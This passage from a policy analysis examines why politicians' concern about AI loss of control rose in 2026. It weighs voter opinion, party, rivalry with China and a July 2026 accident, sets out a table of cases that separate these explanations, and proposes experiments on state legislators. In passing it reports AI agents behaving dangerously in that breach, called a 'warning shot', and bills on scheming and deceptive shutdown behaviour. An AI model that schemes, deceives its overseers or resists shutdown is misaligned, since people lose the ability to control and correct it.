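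A politician who follows voters will therefore talk about jobs, children and data centres, as most senators did in 2023. In the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that by late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, which suggests they knew their support could hurt a candidate.

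Public opinion can explain why a legislator wants to look tough on AI companies, but it is a poor explanation for bills that define scheming or deceptive shutdown behaviour, because few voters have asked for them. It may also explain some of the ambiguity in what senior officials say. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, reads Vance's half-sceptical remarks as positioning for the next presidential election. Galbraith is speculating about Vance's motives, but the remarks would let Vance side with either camp later.

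### What the accidents changed

If visible accidents change minds, concern should have risen after July 2026 in both parties and in several countries, including among people whom arguments had not persuaded. Much of the record fits this prediction. Governments included "loss of control" in the Paris Call after omitting it at four earlier summits. American diplomats went from calling existential risk an ideological fixation to saying that concern about control did not justify a pause.

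The accidents also changed what legislators who already believed the warnings asked for. On 3 September the five sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the laboratories to immediately negotiate a common pace of development, with independent checks. The sponsors' own laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, but the sponsors now wanted a slowdown. They asked companies for it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

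But some officials had acted before news of the breach. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025, Yvette Cooper warned of an "AI Hiroshima" on 6 July, and the Kill Switch Act's sponsors already had a draft. There was also a resignation at Anthropic in September, along with warnings from company heads and an election campaign, so it is hard to say how much of the later concern came from the breach.

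People also interpreted the accident to fit what they already thought. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers. The head of Hugging Face was less alarmed than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump became more scornful. Officials have to pay attention to an accident, but they can't tell from it whether a company was careless or something worse is starting.

### Cases that separate the explanations

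Most officials' behaviour fits several explanations at once. For example, a Republican from a state with many data centres who fears China, distrusts Sam Altman and opposes regulation tells us little about which explanation is right. The cases below are more useful because, in each one, at least one explanation predicts the wrong result.

| Case | What it supports | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
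| Blumenthal took a warning about extinction to be about jobs in May 2023, but spoke of AI escaping control by July | Better information | Accidents, since no comparable one had happened |
| Hawley and Trump, both Republicans, disagreed about the danger in September 2026 | Personal judgment, or different voters | Party |
| Moran wanted to win the race with China, then co-sponsored a shutdown law | Fear of a weapon that threatens its owner | The idea that rivalry with China rules out concern |
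| Newsom vetoed one safety bill, then signed a weaker one that names loss of control | The cost of the remedy | Disbelief as the reason for the veto |
| British ministers sounded much more worried in November 2026 than in April | Accidents, and advisers with nothing to sell | Party, since Labour governed throughout |
| Trump cancelled a voluntary testing order in May 2026 | Fear of losing to China | Distrust of company warnings, which he did not give as his reason |

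Accidents best explain why the change came in 2026. Rivalry with China and the drawbacks of acting best explain why people who accept the danger still want different policies. Expert disagreement matters most for officials like Sullivan, who tried to reach a view and could not. Distrust and party politics explain much of the language officials use, but neither reliably predicts which side they will take.

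### Has anyone experimented on policymakers?

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran the best experiment so far. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each of about 7,300 American state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as that of a man wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. A control group got only basic facts about the think tank.

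Emails containing stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and those containing expert information did about as well. Legislators were as interested in ethical and social arguments as in arguments about economic competition and rivalry with China, regardless of party. This is some evidence that politicians don't respond only to arguments about competition. But the researchers measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, and a legislator may click on a story because it is alarming, unfamiliar or obviously wrong. Also, none of the emails was about AI escaping human control.

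No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI to a weapon changes an official's estimate of the danger. Researchers also have not tested how professional habit and distrust affect officials, and they have not yet shown that donations changed anyone's vote on loss of control.

Distrust would be the easiest of these to test. Researchers could send every state legislator the same short warning, attributed at random to the head of an AI company, a university scientist or a retired intelligence officer, all of whom had agreed to sign it. About 2,400 legislators would get each version. If around 5% usually clicked for more information, a gap of about 1.2 percentage points between two versions would suggest that the signer mattered. The researchers could then ask those who replied how likely they thought the danger was, since a legislator may click on a warning from Sam Altman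 without believing it.
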